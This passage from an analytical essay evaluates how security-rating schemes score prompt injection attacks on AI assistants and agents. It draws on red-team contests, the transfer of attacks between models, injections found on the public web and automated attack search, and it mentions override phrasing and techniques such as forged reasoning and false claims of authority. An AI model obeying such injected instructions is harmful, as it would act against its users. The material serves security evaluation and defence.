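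The defended assistant does far better than in the original study. The attack totals 31 points, which is Beyond High, so it wouldn't stop the assistant from passing at AVA_VAN.5, the most demanding level. On the automotive scale that Röttgermann and colleagues print, three months add only 4 points, which brings the total to 25, the minimum for very low feasibility. Nassi and colleagues rated the same attack in their second-lowest band and left six threats at medium risk.

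The Common Criteria scale and the one used by Nassi and colleagues lead to very different labels for the attack on the defended assistant, mostly because their bands begin at different points. The attack has 31 of 57 possible points of difficulty on the Common Criteria scale (54%) and 11 of 18 on the other (61%). The top Common Criteria band starts at 25 points, or 44% of the maximum. Nassi and colleagues use equal bands, so an attack needs at least 15 points, or 83%, to count as very unlikely. Averaging doesn't explain the difference, since an average is only a sum divided by the number of factors.

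The equal bands also limit what defences can achieve. An unlimited window of opportunity and an everyday question from the user together contribute 5 points, regardless of the other four factors. The total can't fall to the 3 points needed for "very unlikely", so a threat with critical impact stays at medium risk or above however good the defences are. In the standards, an unlimited window of opportunity adds nothing to the attacker's difficulty, but difficulty in other factors can still offset this. Requests for confirmation could in principle reduce the user interaction score, because the attacker would depend on the user approving an action. The study includes such requests among the defences but leaves that score at 2.

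Equal steps can also raise an attack's likelihood rating. On Nassi and colleagues' scale, an attack that takes most of a year to prepare but is as easy as possible in every other respect totals 15 and is rated "very likely", like the calendar attack. On the Common Criteria points, it scores 19 for time alone and needs Moderate attack potential. The automotive points give it a total of about 10 and high feasibility, which is closer to Nassi and colleagues' rating.

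No evidence from real injections supports either set of bands, so there is no good reason to call one of them correct. They differ in how much they rely on the analyst's judgement. On the Common Criteria points, four untested estimates are enough to take an assistant from failing at every level to withstanding the attack at the highest one. An error of one level in any single estimate wouldn't change the result, since the total would still be at least 27. A larger error could change it. If the attacker needed no inside knowledge at all, the total would be 20, and the assistant would fail at AVA_VAN.5. An analyst who wrongly assumes that attackers need experts, inside knowledge and months of work also adds points under three factors through a single mistake.

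### Google's response

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defences, met the researchers in March and sent a statement for the paper in June. It thanked them for helping it to find and stop a new kind of prompt injection attack, but called their scenarios theoretical. That description is odd because the attacks had opened real windows, although the only victims were the researchers.

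Google said it had moved engineers to the problem and brought forward work already in progress. It now asked users to approve sensitive operations on their data, on connected devices or across apps. It also improved its detection of suspicious links and deployed classifiers, programs that look for malicious instructions in the content the assistant reads. Google tested these changes by rerunning the original attacks along with many variations.

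These measures overlap only partly with the five defences in the rating. Both include requests for confirmation, but Google doesn't mention comparing the assistant's behaviour with and without outside content in its statement. The "unlikely" rating therefore applies to the researchers' proposal, not to Gemini with Google's changes. Google gave no rating. Its tests are evidence that known attacks and close variants of them stopped working, but they don't establish how much effort a new attack would take. In CAISI's test of a different agent, new attacks did far better than existing ones, which is a reason to treat resistance to known attacks separately from the difficulty of creating new ones.

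### Fifty-six attacks under four general schemes

Most security teams don't use attack potential. They rank vulnerabilities with general-purpose schemes, and Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether four of these can tell attacks on language models apart. One was CVSS, including its scores for impact. The others were:

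- DREAD, a Microsoft scheme that averages scores out of 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, number of affected users and discoverability.
- The OWASP Risk Rating, from a project on web security, which scores 15 factors out of 10 and multiplies likelihood by impact.
- Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree that gives a priority instead of a number. A software supplier may defer a fix, schedule it, bring it forward or make it immediately.

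The researchers used 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven types, including prompt injection, jailbreaks (which get a model to break its own rules) and attacks that poison a model's training data. Scoring by hand would have taken experts months, so the researchers had three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity) do it. They then averaged the three scores for each factor and reviewed the reasoning.

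The table below shows their results for the eight prompt injections. The exploitability scores are calculated by applying the CVSS formula to the levels they list, and the highest possible score is 3.89.

| Prompt injection | DREAD | CVSS | CVSS exploitability | OWASP | SSVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request to ignore instructions | 7.6 | 7.5 | 3.89 | 3.3 | immediate |
| Indirect, through a file | 7.4 | 5.9 | 1.62 | 3.8 | immediate |
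| General framework for injections | 7.2 | 8.2 | 3.89 | 3.7 | immediate |
| Indirect, through images and sounds | 7.2 | 6.9 | 1.62 | 4.1 | immediate |
| Indirect, generated automatically | 8.0 | 9.3 | 3.89 | 3.8 | immediate |
| Backdoor with a trigger | 7.2 | 6.9 | 1.62 | 4.4 | immediate |
| Tampering with the chat history | 6.2 | 5.9 | 1.62 | 2.6 | defer |
| Deceiving a model that acts as a judge | 6.2 | 6.5 | 2.22 | 1.9 | immediate |

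Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the schemes are inadequate because the scores vary too little. Their strongest evidence comes from individual factors. The attacker works over a network in 55 of the 56 attacks, and 53 have a published proof of concept, so these two factors barely distinguish one attack from another. For most DREAD factors, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is around 10% within each type of attack. The complexity factor in CVSS varies more, and Mansour Bahar and Wazan consider it the most useful factor in that scheme.

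The paper reports a coefficient of variation of 21.06% for the reproducibility of prompt injections. This is one of its larger figures, but it is doubtful because the eight listed scores give 14.8%. The same calculation reproduces the paper's figure for one of the jailbreak types, so the formula isn't the problem. The corrected value slightly strengthens the paper's case because it means the scores vary even less.

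The total scores vary more than the conclusion suggests. CVSS scores for the eight injections range from 5.9 (medium) to 9.3 (critical). SSVC barely separates them, giving seven of the eight the same result. The exception is tampering with the chat history, which the raters put at the lowest level of every factor.

However, variation in scores doesn't show that a scheme is accurate. Random scores would also vary a great deal, and an accurate scheme would give similar scores to eight equally easy attacks. Testing whether a scheme separates easy injections from hard ones requires an independent measure of difficulty, such as how long people of different skill take to make each attack work. This study has no such measure, so it can't show that the factors that vary are accurate, although it can show that a factor is useless when its value is nearly always the same.

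Some of the differences between the ratings look wrong. Three of the eight attacks are indirect injections. The raters scored two of them, one delivered through a file and the other through images or sounds, as complex and requiring user action, which gives an exploitability of 1.62. They scored the third, which is generated automatically, as simple and requiring no user action, which gives the maximum of 3.89. The descriptions of the attacks don't obviously justify this difference, because poisoned content has no effect until an agent reads it, however the attacker wrote the text.

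The OWASP scheme has a more basic problem as a measure of effort. Mansour Bahar and Wazan define its skill factor as the expertise an attack needs, and a higher value raises the likelihood. An attack that takes more skill therefore scores as more likely, the reverse of how attack potential works. A separate factor, ease of exploitation, has the opposite effect and makes easier attacks score as more likely. Combining the eight likelihood factors as the scheme prescribes gives values between 5.8 and 6.9 out of 10 for all eight injections, so most of the spread in the OWASP column comes from impact. DREAD also mixes likelihood and impact, since damage and the number of affected users make up two fifths of its score.

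Using language models as raters makes the results harder to interpret. To validate the method, the researchers had the models score nine known software vulnerabilities and compared the scores with published ones. They describe the two sets as closely aligned. In their comparison, the CVSS levels match exactly for seven of the nine vulnerabilities, but the SSVC levels match for only one. Even the CVSS result may overstate the models' accuracy, because language models learn from text like the published scores for old vulnerabilities.

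The models also misapplied some of the factors. GPT-4o scored discoverability by how well researchers knew about a threat, and Llama counted the attacker's own typing as user interaction. The reviewers asked questions until the models changed their answers, which was sensible when a model had misapplied a definition. But when GPT-4o gave two jailbreaks identical scores, they asked for distinct evaluations and got them. Reviewers shouldn't request variation in a study that measures how much scores vary. Averaging the scores had the opposite effect, since it reduced the differences between models. It's hard to say how much of the final spread comes from the scoring schemes and how much from the way the researchers used them.

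Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggest that future schemes add more levels to factors such as complexity, consider what the particular model does and what data it holds, and include a factor for how often an attack succeeds. More levels would help with the problem they found, because CVSS 3.1 rates an attack as either simple or complex, and properly separating easy injections from hard ones takes more than two categories.

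### A hospital assistant scored along whole attack paths

Prompt injection attacks may get similar ratings only because analysts score them in isolation. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) accept that CVSS distinguishes poorly between individual attacks on language models, but argue that it does better when applied to whole attack paths. Their example is an assistant for patients and doctors that reads health records and calls outside services such as translators and medical databases.

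They drew attack–defence trees, diagrams that start from a harmful outcome and branch into the steps leading to it. The three outcomes are a wrong medical instruction, a leak of patient records, and a loss of access to the records. Each step gets the CVSS exploitability score of a known software vulnerability that resembles it. As in EVITA, the rating is that of the easiest option when there are alternatives, and of the hardest step when all must succeed. The analyst rates impact only at the outcome, to avoid counting the same harm at every step.

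In their tree, a prompt injection that leads to a wrong medical instruction has two stages. First the attacker gains control of what reaches the model. There are five ways to do this:

| Way in | Exploitability | With defences |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over a user's account | 2.84 | 0.71 |
| Taking over a user's computer | 3.89 | 1.62 |
| Being a malicious user | 2.84 | 1.23 |
| Stealing an access key | 2.07 | 0.90 |
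| Intercepting the connection | 2.22 | 0.71 |

The easiest first step is to take over a user's computer, which scores 3.89 for exploitability. The attacker then injects instructions directly or indirectly, and both also score 3.89. Since 3.89 is the maximum, the whole path has the highest possible exploitability. Adding 3.60 for a high impact on the integrity of medical advice gives a total of about 7.5 out of 10.

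Many other paths in the three trees also score about 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi call the concentration striking and attribute it to their assumptions that attackers reach the system over a network, need no special access and cause one kind of serious harm. They add that equal scores don't mean equal risks, and that the trees show where each path is weak. That is a fair defence of the trees but a less convincing one of the scores, because analysing whole paths was supposed to produce the differences in score that individual attacks lacked. It mostly didn't for the undefended system, where the scores still don't distinguish direct from indirect injection.

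Protecting all five entry points, with measures such as stronger login checks and restricted keys, lowers the path's exploitability score from 3.89 to 1.62. Adding only guardrails around the model lowers it to 2.22. Combining both, with a person approving important medical actions, also gives 1.62, because the first stage is then the harder one and sets the score. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as a practical advantage, since it helps engineers avoid adding defences that don't lower the score further.

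The comparison depends on the tree, which doesn't fit attacks like the one by calendar invitation. In the tree, indirect injection starts with one of the same five ways in as direct injection. But an attacker can send a victim an invitation or a poisoned document without taking over an account, stealing a key or intercepting a connection, so better login checks wouldn't stop them. In this model, such checks still lower the score for indirect injection, so an engineer who relied on the scores would spend money on the wrong protections.

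Having only two levels of complexity is also a problem when rating guardrails. Nagaraja and Bahsi represent several different guardrails, including rewriting the input and marking off data from instructions, as a change from low to high complexity. Each one lowers the exploitability score of the injection step from 3.89 to 2.22. Adding a second guardrail of this kind does not lower the score further, and a filter that stops only clumsy injections lowers it as much as one that also stops skilled attackers.

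The rule for complexity can make a system look safer when it has more weaknesses. The injection step is rated as simple or complex according to the majority of the ways in, and a tie counts as complex. Four of the current five are simple. If an analyst discovered three more, all complex, the tie would make the injection step count as complex and lower the path's score from 3.89 to 2.22, although the four simple ways in would still be open. An attacker picks the easiest way in, so finding more that are complex shouldn't improve the rating.

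The two studies that use CVSS differ widely on indirect injection. Mansour Bahar and Wazan give two such attacks an exploitability of 1.62 and a third 3.89, and Nagaraja and Bahsi also give 3.89. The calendar attack works over a network, is simple and needs no access rights, but depends on the user asking a question, so it scores 2.84. All of this disagreement comes from whether the attack is judged complex and whether asking an assistant an everyday question counts as user interaction. CVSS 3.1 has no middle value for either. The scale that Nassi and colleagues devised has one for user interaction, because it distinguishes between things users do often, rarely and never. This is probably its most useful departure from the automotive standard.

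## Elapsed time when an attack can be copied

None of these ratings has separate scores for developing an injection and for reusing someone else's. Nassi and colleagues entered a single value for preparation time, and CVSS has no time factor. Yet a researcher might spend a week finding a calendar event title that makes an assistant open the windows, while the next person only has to paste it.

Evaluators of smartcards, the chips in bank cards and passports, have long rated attacks whose instructions can be shared. They give one score for discovering an attack and another for repeating it.

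### Two phases and two sets of points

The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) replaces the general Common Criteria points when evaluators rate attacks on smartcards. The identification phase covers discovering an attack and showing that it succeeds, and it produces a script of step-by-step instructions. The exploitation phase covers following that script to repeat the attack on another instance of the product. The guidance separates the two because people who rely on a certificate need to know what an attack requires "once a script is published on the Internet". Evaluators score every factor in both phases and add up all the points.

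| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| | under a day | 1 | 3 |
| | under a week | 2 | 4 |
| | under a month | 3 | 6 |
| | over a month | 5 | 8 |
| | over four months (exceptional cases) | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | layman | 0 | 0 |
| | proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | expert | 5 | 4 |
| | multiple experts | 7 | 6 |

A day's work adds 1 point in identification and 3 in exploitation, so time that every attacker must spend counts for more than time that only the first attacker spends. Standard equipment adds 1 point in identification and 2 in exploitation, and specialised equipment adds 3 and 4. Public knowledge of the product and fewer than ten samples add no points in either phase.

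The rating bands have the same names as in the general methodology but start at higher totals. Here each name refers to the strongest attacker that the product withstands.

| Total points | The product withstands attackers of |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | no rated level |
| 16–20 | Basic potential |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic potential |
| 25–30 | Moderate potential |
| 31 or more | High potential |

*Walking through the attack rating methodology to manage the trust* (Thiebeauld, 2015) gives a worked example in which an attacker extracts an encryption key from a secure chip. Identification takes an expert up to a month with critical knowledge and specialised equipment, for 17 points. Exploitation takes a proficient person up to a day with specialised equipment, for 9 points. The total is 26 points, below the 31 the chip needed to pass. Although the second attacker has the script, their work still accounts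 for about a third of the total.

The script can also contain everything needed for the attack. If the discoverer extracts a secret key that all the cards share, the script includes that key, so the guidance generally allows no points for exploitation. Similarly, the text of an injection is both the instructions and the attack. But unlike the shared key, which works on every card, an injection may fail on the next assistant.

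The guidance assumes that whoever discovers an attack shares everything with later attackers. A footnote describes this as a worst case, since rival criminal groups may keep their methods to themselves. The assumption is less pessimistic for prompt injection, because an attacker who uses an injection has to deliver a copy of it to every victim. The company that runs the assistant may also receive a copy, which it can use to improve its defences.

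The time and expertise that went into developing a new type of attack count only until the attack is "mature", or routine. After that they earn no points, even when an evaluator applies the attack to a product that nobody has attacked in that way before. The certification body chooses the maturity date and agrees it with an expert group on smartcard attacks. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes a version for the European certification scheme, *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), which contains the same two phases and the same maturity rule.

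### Three scores for one calendar invitation

Suppose an expert spends just under a week developing an invitation that makes an assistant open the windows. This is more effort than Nassi and colleagues assumed for their typical attack. A second attacker with no special skill then sends the same invitation to somebody else in a few minutes. Both attackers use an ordinary laptop, and neither needs confidential information about the assistant.

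| Factor | Identification by the discoverer | Exploitation by the copier | Total | Total once mature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Expertise | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access to samples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Points | 8 | 2 | 10 | 3 |

The official rating on the first day is 10, so the assistant does not withstand any rated level of attacker. The 2 points for exploitation cover what each later attacker needs, which is only a laptop. Once the attack is mature, the rating drops to 3. The final column assumes that the text works without changes, because adapting it to a particular assistant could add points.

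All three numbers fall in the lowest band, so the maturity rule doesn't affect the verdict on this assistant. It would affect the verdict on an assistant that looked secure, such as the defended one that Nassi and colleagues proposed. Identifying the attack they imagined against that assistant scores 19 smartcard points: 5 for several months of work, 5 for expertise, 6 for critical knowledge and 3 for a cluster of processors.

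If every later attacker had to repeat the months of work with the same skill and equipment, exploitation would add 16 points, and the total of 35 would put the assistant in the top band. If anyone could send the finished text from a laptop, exploitation would add only 2 points, and the total of 21 would mean the assistant withstands only Enhanced-Basic attackers. Once the attack was mature, the total would fall to 11, which earns no rating. The assistant and the effort of the first attack are the same in all three cases. Even 11 overstates the difficulty of copying the attack, because most of those points are for inside knowledge and a cluster that the copier doesn't need.

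Copying also limits how high an injection can score. If experts in several fields work for more than four months with ordinary equipment and public information, and a layman can then reuse the result in minutes, the total is 16, the bottom of the Basic band. Under the general Common Criteria points, five months of the same work scores 23, and the product passes at AVA_VAN.4. An evaluator who used the general points for a copyable injection could therefore certify an assistant as resistant to attackers of Moderate potential even though a layman with the text could attack it successfully.

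### What the sum leaves out

Adding the scores for identification and exploitation hides how the difficulty is divided between them, which is the most useful thing about scoring them separately. For example, a fraudster might telephone users and spend an afternoon persuading each one to paste harmful instructions into an assistant. The trick is obvious to anyone with some skill, so identification scores 3 points (2 for expertise and 1 for equipment). Exploitation scores 7 (3 for time, 2 for expertise and 2 for equipment). The total is 10, the same as for the calendar invitation.

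The fraudster can manage perhaps two victims a day, while a copier can send the invitation to ten thousand people in a morning. A company that expects many ordinary attackers should therefore worry much more about an attack that scores 8 and 2 than one that scores 3 and 7. Both attacks total 10, so a reader can't tell them apart if the safety case quotes only the total.

O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, raises a similar concern about connected devices. He chairs a group of attack specialists at GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure chips and devices. He says people apply the smartcard method where it was never meant to be used because few accepted alternatives exist. Many connected devices have their own keys, so losing one key breaks only one device unless somebody finds an easy way to repeat the attack on the others, which he calls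 catastrophic. His group is working on ratings suited to software attacks, and his slides list AI agents as a new topic under the time needed to find a weakness.

It isn't clear yet who would decide when an injection is mature. Smartcard evaluators have a standing committee for this, but Thiebeauld noted in 2015 that no active committee existed outside secure chips and payment terminals. An evaluator applying the rule to an AI agent would have to decide the date themselves, and that decision could remove ten points from a rating.

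### Old attacks on a newer model

The copier's score of 2 assumes that the copied text still works. CAISI's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet directly checks that assumption. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one succeeded 81% of the time.

CAISI used AgentDojo, a test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates four settings for an agent: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent receives a legitimate task from its user and, while doing it, reads data containing an instruction to perform a harmful task. The agent counts as hijacked if it completes the harmful task.

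The red team, a group of testers acting as attackers, developed its attacks on a random sample of the user tasks in the office setting and tested them on the rest, so the 81% is a result for reused text. The attacks also succeeded in the other three settings, which suggests that someone copying them needn't know much about the victim's agent.

The two percentages correspond fairly well to the two phases. Sending the existing attacks took almost no work but succeeded only 11% of the time, because the new model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor did. Someone then had to repeat the identification work, after which reuse was easy again. CAISI doesn't report how long the red team needed, so the experiment can't show how many points to restore. The "several days" mentioned in its post were spent repairing and extending the test framework.

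An attacker who copies an attack may avoid some of that work by sending the same text to the same agent again. CAISI tested attacks with five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after all 25. Whether repetition is enough depends on the attacker's goal, because success rates differed widely between goals.

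### From one model to another

One model from 2024 is limited evidence, but public competitions have since produced far more. Gray Swan AI, a company that runs contests in attacking AI systems, held one in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The attacks included direct and indirect injections.

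The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one attack per harmful behaviour, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of the 44 behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attacks per behaviour, the success rate was close to 100% for most models. The attacks also worked on two models that hadn't been in the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. One template that needed only a new harmful request inserted succeeded on 58% of behaviours with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% with Llama 3.3 70B. In a talk that December, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) put the share of attacks that carry over to other models at 15% to 50%.

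These results favour an attacker who copies old attacks and tries them in turn. But most of the 19 models had been targets in the contest, so some of the attacks were run on the models they were written for.

A second contest focused on indirect injection and gives a clearer picture of how attacks transfer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and showed no sign of it in its final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 (roughly 200 attempts per success) to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro (roughly 12). Real attackers would probably need more attempts, because participants could see the conversation leading up to the injection and knew which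 action to trigger.

The organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and on two that weren't in the contest. Of these attacks, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. These figures include attacks first found on the same model. At least half of the 44 attacks found on Opus worked on it again, so fewer than 2% of the attacks found on other models can have worked on Opus.

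The success of a copied attack depended heavily on where its author had found it:

| Model on which the attack was found | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% on rerun | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

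Attacks found on robust models usually work on weaker ones, but the reverse is rare. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes transfer as going only from robust to weaker models, which is slightly too strong, since some attacks found on Sonnet did work on Opus. Finding an attack on a strong model is harder, but the attacker gets a text that works in many places. The 44 attacks from Opus are a small sample, and participants could adapt a text that had worked elsewhere, which may make transfer look easier than it is.

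In the rerun, copied attacks worked less than half as often on a new version of a model as on the older one. Attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, which nobody had attacked in the contest, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the gap arises because some of the attacks had been written for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but even if all of those had worked, the remaining attacks would still have succeeded against it about 36% of the time.

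Copying worked less well in the most recent replay. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) collected 4,371 attacks from a contest to make a bank's payment agent send money to forbidden recipients, then ran them on 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. At the three levels where the rules allowed some recipients and forbade others, 73 of 2,809 attacks got money to a forbidden recipient on at least one model, and only one did so on five models.

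That 2.6% isn't comparable with the transfer rates from Gray Swan's contests, because Uchibeke replayed failed attempts as well as successful ones. The attacks were direct injections, since the attackers talked to the agent themselves. Uchibeke also works for the company whose payment check the benchmark evaluates. Two of the 790 contest sessions at those levels produced half of the successes. When he replayed whole conversations instead of only the last message, one group of 103 attempts using forged receipts accounted for 111 of the 113 successes at the second level. Someone copying attacks like those needs the whole conversation and has to replay it.

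### Copied injections on the public web

Contests show what copied text can do, but their participants are paid to find new attacks. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) studied what people actually post by searching 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts, from an October 2025 crawl. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, spread across only 285 hosts. Using two other search services, they raised the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts.

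The researchers grouped the injections into 363 templates, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of cases. The most common appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts. These figures exaggerate the scale of copying for two reasons. The search looked for 3,963 known phrases, such as instructions to ignore previous instructions, so it would have missed an injection with original wording. Many of the repeats also come from one website that puts the same text on all its pages, and four of the ten most common templates each appeared on a single host.

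Site owners often used these texts to make scraping programs return useless results, to forbid the reuse of personal data or to detect automated visitors. Most of the texts weren't attempts to steal anything, and only 13 of the 15,387 tried to extract secrets or hidden instructions from an AI system. The study is therefore good evidence that people reuse injections, but much weaker evidence about how criminals do it.

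Once posted, an injection can stay in place without further effort. Archived copies of pages that had an injection in October 2025 showed one on 93% of them three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. These figures can mislead because they leave out injections that had disappeared before October 2025. Following injections forwards in time gives a shorter lifespan. Of 4,608 injections placed in ordinary page elements, about a third had gone by January 2026, for instance because a job listing had closed. Injections in the hidden headers that a web server sends with a page may last longer.

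Few of the texts worked when Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, with each page presented in four formats. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models reading plain text followed them most often, in 8% of runs, while closed commercial models did so in 5 of 800 runs. Some of the apparent resistance with raw web pages arose because the page was too long for the model to process. The models also had no tools, so the test doesn't measure how often a full agent would take a harmful action.

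A success rate of 1.6% is low for an attacker with one target, but the low rate matters less to someone who has posted the text once and is waiting for thousands of different assistants to read it. The attacks behind this figure were mostly blunt commands to drop the current task, so it is a poor guide to how well the best contest attacks would do if somebody posted them.

### Scoring a copy that needs repair

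When copied text fails, the copier has to repeat some of the identification work. How much depends on whether they can fix the text or have to find a new attack. Under the smartcard guidance, a proficient attacker can follow existing procedures and adjust settings as a manual describes, but adapting a complex technique to a particular target or its defences takes an expert.

| What the attacker has to do | Identification | Exploitation | Total |
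|---|---|---|---|
| Send a mature attack unchanged | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Spend an afternoon rewording it, with some skill | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Develop a new attack in under a week, as an expert | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The contest results suggest that small repairs are often enough on weaker models. Dziemian and colleagues found one group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. The bottom row is more realistic for Claude Opus 4.5, against which hardly any text from other models worked. The attacker does have to spend more time in that case, but the row is still in the lowest band, so the added time isn't enough to give an agent a rating unless the attacker also needs rarer resources.

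An attacker will try the top row first, since sending an old text takes almost no effort, and an evaluator can do the same. If any attack from a large collection of old ones works on the deployed agent, the top row applies and the evaluator doesn't need to estimate an expert's time. If none works, the evaluator has a reason to award points for adaptation, though only against attacks in that collection. The best collections are hard to get. Dziemian and colleagues gave the full contest data to the British and American government institutes and offer tests on the selected attacks on request. They published only 95 attacks, all found on Qwen, none of which worked on a closed commercial model. Collections also go out of date, which is one reason Gray Swan repeats the contest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

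The maturity rule needs changing for agents. Once smartcard evaluators stop awarding development points for an attack, they never resume. That makes sense for a card, which often can't be updated after it leaves the factory, while attackers keep learning. But the company behind an AI agent can replace the model overnight, and an attack text that worked on the old model may then take an afternoon or a week to repair. The techniques seem to last longer than the texts. Forged reasoning, for example, was among the common strategies in both the 2025 and the 2026 contest papers. It would make sense to treat a technique as permanently mature, but to rescore the work of adapting it for each version of the model.

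## Expertise and equipment when software writes the attack

A program that uses a language model can repair a copied injection, even if the person who runs it knows little about prompt injection. The higher scores for such repairs are based on a skilled person doing the work. When a program does it, an evaluator has to decide whether to score the skill of the person who ran the program, the skill of whoever wrote it, or the program itself as equipment.

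### The person who runs the program

The Joint Interpretation Library defines the four levels of expertise in more detail than Common Criteria does. The table summarizes the Library's definitions and gives an example of each level from prompt injection.

| Level | What the attacker can do | Example with prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Layman | nothing that takes particular expertise | paste a text that someone else wrote |
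| Proficient | follow detailed procedures, adjust settings as a manual describes, run off-the-shelf tools | run a ready-made attack program |
| Expert | devise new attacks, adapt complex ones to a target or its defences, or run tools that a manual can't teach | invent a new kind of injection, or build the attack program |
| Multiple experts | expert work in strictly different fields | write the injection and also break the encryption on the victim's mail |

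Only the expert has to innovate and adapt, but an attacker can also be rated proficient or expert just for being able to operate certain tools. Someone who can run ordinary test equipment from its manual is proficient. Someone who can run a focused ion beam station, a machine that cuts and rewires chips, is an expert even if the attack is well known, because operating it takes long training.

A packaged program that writes injections is much closer to ordinary test equipment. The user describes the goal, connects the program to the target and pays for the attacking model. These tasks require a proficient user, though a layman could probably manage if the interface were simple enough.

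This only helps attackers who can get the program. Test laboratories often have procedures that outsiders lack, and the guidance tells evaluators to rate an attack by how hard it would be for outsiders. Many of the best injection programs are also unavailable to outsiders. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, from Google DeepMind, that most researchers withhold their code and attacking models because they worry about misuse. The only reproducible open-source program the team found had a very low success rate, even against older models. An outsider who wants a better one has to build it, which takes an expert.

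### The program as equipment

The Joint Interpretation Library counts software and online services as equipment, along with hardware. It sorts equipment mainly by purchase price.

| Level | Availability | Purchase price | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | in shops or online | up to €10,000 | a PC, a high-end graphics card, software for automated testing |
| Specialised | takes some effort to get | €10,000 to €200,000 | hundreds of linked PCs, longer attack programs that someone has to write |
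| Bespoke | specially made, restricted or very expensive | over €200,000 | advanced chip-analysis machines, very sophisticated software |

Prices don't help much in rating a language model that attackers rent by the query. The Joint Interpretation Library's examples of equipment are more useful. They list a single graphics card (GPU) as standard equipment, whereas Nassi and colleagues rated it a step above a laptop. The library's lists are expected to change as computing gets cheaper and tools become easier to find.

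Software can belong to any of the three levels. If an attacker writes a complex program during the identification phase, the evaluator may score it as bespoke equipment or score the time and expertise that went into it. This choice can decide the rating. Suppose an expert spends three weeks writing an attack program on an ordinary PC, and a layman then sends the resulting injection from a laptop. If the evaluator scores time and expertise, identification gets 9 points and exploitation gets 2, and the total of 11 is too low for any rating. But under the guidance, an attack that uses bespoke equipment should be rated at least Moderate, which starts at 25 points, so classifying the program as equipment would be enough to make the agent look far more secure.

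That minimum suits an expensive machine but not software that attackers can copy. Evaluators should therefore score the work of writing an attack program under time and expertise, and treat a program already in circulation as standard equipment.

### Two kinds of automated search

Gradient-based search requires the target model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so it works directly only on models whose developers publish them. A program uses the weights to estimate which small changes to a text would make the harmful response more likely, tries some of them, keeps the best and repeats. The resulting text often looks like gibberish. Black-box search requires only the target's replies. A second language model proposes injections, the program tries them on the target, and the second model refines the most promising ones.

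In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted one method of each kind to AgentDojo. They paired five ordinary tasks with four harmful ones in each of AgentDojo's four settings, which gave 80 pairs. They attacked two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, and GPT-5, a frontier model at the time. GPT-5 was also the attacking model in the black-box search.

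Black-box search did better than gradient-based search despite having less access to the model. When the programs had to find a single injection that worked across many tasks, black-box search succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.1% for gradient-based search. Hofer and colleagues couldn't run the black-box search on Gemma for technical reasons. The gradients contributed little, since a version of the gradient-based search that picked its changes at random did about as well. An evaluator therefore shouldn't award expertise points to an attack just because it uses difficult mathematics.

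GPT-5 was much harder to attack. The black-box search succeeded 4.7% of the time, although at least one of four independent attempts worked on 30% of the pairs. Many of the commands that worked on Qwen included claims of authority, which GPT-5 tended to ignore. It also often responded with a question to the user instead of acting, which stopped the attack.

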